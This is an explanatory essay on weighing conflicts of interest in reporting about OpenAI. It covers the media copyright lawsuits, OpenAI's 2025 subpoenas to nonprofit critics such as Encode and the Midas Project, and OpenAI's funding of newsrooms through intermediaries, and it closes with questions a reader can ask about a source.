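Lawsuits also create conflicts of interest. The New York Times, the New York Daily News and 15 other media organisations are suing OpenAI, which they accused in July 2026 of withholding evidence, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The Times says OpenAI infringed its copyrights. The Intercept is suing too, and when the Justice Department filed a brief supporting OpenAI, the outlet covered it in *Trump Admin Tells Court* (Hurowitz, 2026), under a headline about letting OpenAI "rip off" its articles. Readers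 should be wary when these publications predict who will win the copyright cases or say what outcome would be fair. The conflict is much weaker when they report on chatbots and teenagers, because a finding about teenagers' safety wouldn't decide a copyright claim.

A rival company has the opposite incentive to a funded commentator. Musk runs xAI, which competes with OpenAI, so people expect him to criticise OpenAI whether or not it has done anything wrong. His criticism is therefore weak evidence by itself, and praise from him would be more informative. If he produced an authentic document, though, readers could judge it without trusting him.

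### OpenAI's subpoenas to its critics

In 2025 OpenAI tried to find out through the courts who was funding its critics. Musk had sued to stop the company from becoming a for-profit, and OpenAI subpoenaed nonprofits that had also opposed the conversion. They included the San Francisco Foundation, the Future of Life Institute, the AI regulation campaign group Encode, and the Midas Project, a watchdog with one employee.

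In *OpenAI #15*, the blogger thezvi reprinted the nine demands to Encode along with statements from both sides. Several were about Musk, such as one for records of any donations from him. But another asked for the identity of every funder, with amounts and dates, and another for all documents about SB 53, a California bill on transparency and whistleblowers at large AI companies.

Kwon's explanation was that Encode had filed a brief supporting Musk without fully disclosing its funding, and OpenAI wanted to know whether a competitor was behind it. He called subpoenas routine in litigation and said that lawyers usually first ask for "all" documents and then negotiate. He also said that OpenAI hadn't opposed SB 53. The Decoder reported that Ann O'Leary, an OpenAI lawyer, said the groups continued to "duck, dodge, bob, and weave on who is really funding them".

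Encode's general counsel, Nathan Calvin, said Musk had never funded the group or spoken to it. He thought OpenAI was using the lawsuit to intimidate critics while legislators were still debating SB 53. In *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI* (Field, 2025), Tyler Johnston, who runs the Midas Project, said he wouldn't have minded a question about Musk but objected to handing over every funder's name and all of his documents on OpenAI's governance. His group had taken in less than $75,000 the previous year. After the subpoenas, every insurer he approached refused to cover the group, and at least one cited the dispute between OpenAI and Musk.

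OpenAI's suspicion had some basis. Encode has received money from the Future of Life Institute, where Musk is an adviser, according to an article on the website of MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange. That link is indirect and compatible with Calvin's denial. Kwon's statements contained no evidence that Musk had paid for any group's campaign.

The breadth of the demands is harder to defend. Michael Page, a former litigator who once worked at OpenAI, pointed out that Encode's brief already included information about its funding, and that the Midas Project and two other subpoenaed groups hadn't filed a brief in Musk's case. Page also had an interest, and he disclosed that he had worked with several of the groups on a letter opposing the restructuring. But anyone can check his claim about the briefs against the court record.

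The magistrate judge who had let OpenAI investigate Musk's attempt to buy the company also had doubts, and said in August that the court was reconsidering after seeing the scope of OpenAI's requests. *OpenAI Denied Discovery On Musk's Buy Offer, Meta's Role* (Koenig, 2025) reports that on August 29 the court blocked further requests about Musk's offer and Meta's possible part in it. Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, wrote that "this doesn't seem great" and that speaking up might put his career at risk. Criticism of an employer deserves extra weight when it may endanger the critic's career, for the same reason that criticism of a funder does.

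OpenAI won the case because Musk sued too late, according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Magistrate Judge Wang agrees with Plaintiffs’ motion to get depositions* (2026). Readers can't tell from that outcome who funded the critics.

O'Leary's question about funding was fair, and readers should ask the same one about ConnectSafely. If Musk had been paying Encode, readers would have had good reason to discount its opinions of OpenAI, though not its legal arguments. But a small group that tells readers who its main donors are can reasonably refuse to hand its private messages and complete donor list to a company it criticises, and that refusal isn't evidence of a secret backer.

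### OpenAI's money for newsrooms

OpenAI also funds journalism, including some of the outlets that cover it. Richard Tofel, who used to run the business side of the investigative newsroom ProPublica, calls OpenAI the leading corporate supporter of American journalism. Tofel (2026) writes in *How to Think About All That Funding from Open AI* that the company has given US newsrooms $25 million in cash over the last few years, many times as much as Microsoft or Google. Much of the money passed through two nonprofits, the American Journalism Project and the Lenfest Institute.

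The American Journalism Project gave grants to 31 local news organisations under its first deal with OpenAI, and OpenAI renewed its $5 million commitment in July 2026, according to Axios's *OpenAI renews $5M bet on local news* (2026). Axios also gets money from OpenAI. Nieman Lab (2025) reported that in January 2025 Axios became the first news company whose newsrooms OpenAI funded directly. According to Columbia Journalism Review, OpenAI now pays to start 13 of Axios's local newsletters under a three-year deal and may train its models on Axios's free articles.

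Axios has still published bad news about OpenAI, its funder, including the Youth AI Safety Institute's verdict on ChatGPT for Teens. But other outlets covered that verdict too, so ignoring it would have done little to protect OpenAI. Readers could learn more from how Axios handles a damaging story that no other outlet has.

Werdmuller (2026), in *The Lenfest AI Collaborative has additional funding*, recalls hiring two AI fellows through the Lenfest programme when he was senior director of technology at ProPublica. He writes that he never felt pressure to abandon the newsroom's careful approach to AI. His account is good evidence about whether anyone pressured him, but weaker evidence about whether the programme's funding had subtler effects, such as making him want to return the favour.

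Tofel advises newsrooms that accept money from AI companies to assume it will stop one day, and to spend more on investigating those companies as they accept more of it. He doesn't want newsrooms to refuse the money, but he does want them to name the AI company, and not just the intermediary, when they tell audiences who paid for an AI project. A reader who sees only "supported by the Lenfest Institute" can't tell that OpenAI's money is involved.

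He is a good example of a commentator with ties. The American Journalism Project and the Lenfest Institute are occasional consulting clients of his, as he discloses when he introduces them in his article. Both distribute OpenAI's money, yet he argues that OpenAI gives it largely as marketing and perhaps to weaken support for regulation. He has little to gain from offending his clients' donor, so the tie makes his criticism more credible. But he is inferring OpenAI's motives and offers no internal documents as evidence.

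### Questions for a reader

1. Is there a way to check the claim without trusting the speaker? If so, the check matters more than the funding.
2. Who gains if people believe it: a funder, a funder's rival, or one side in a lawsuit?
3. How likely is it that the speaker would have said the same thing if it were false?
4. If the speaker is criticising a funder, would the criticism cost that funder anything?
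5. What does a source with different funders include that this one leaves out?
6. Would the same tie seem just as important if the speaker had reached the opposite conclusion?
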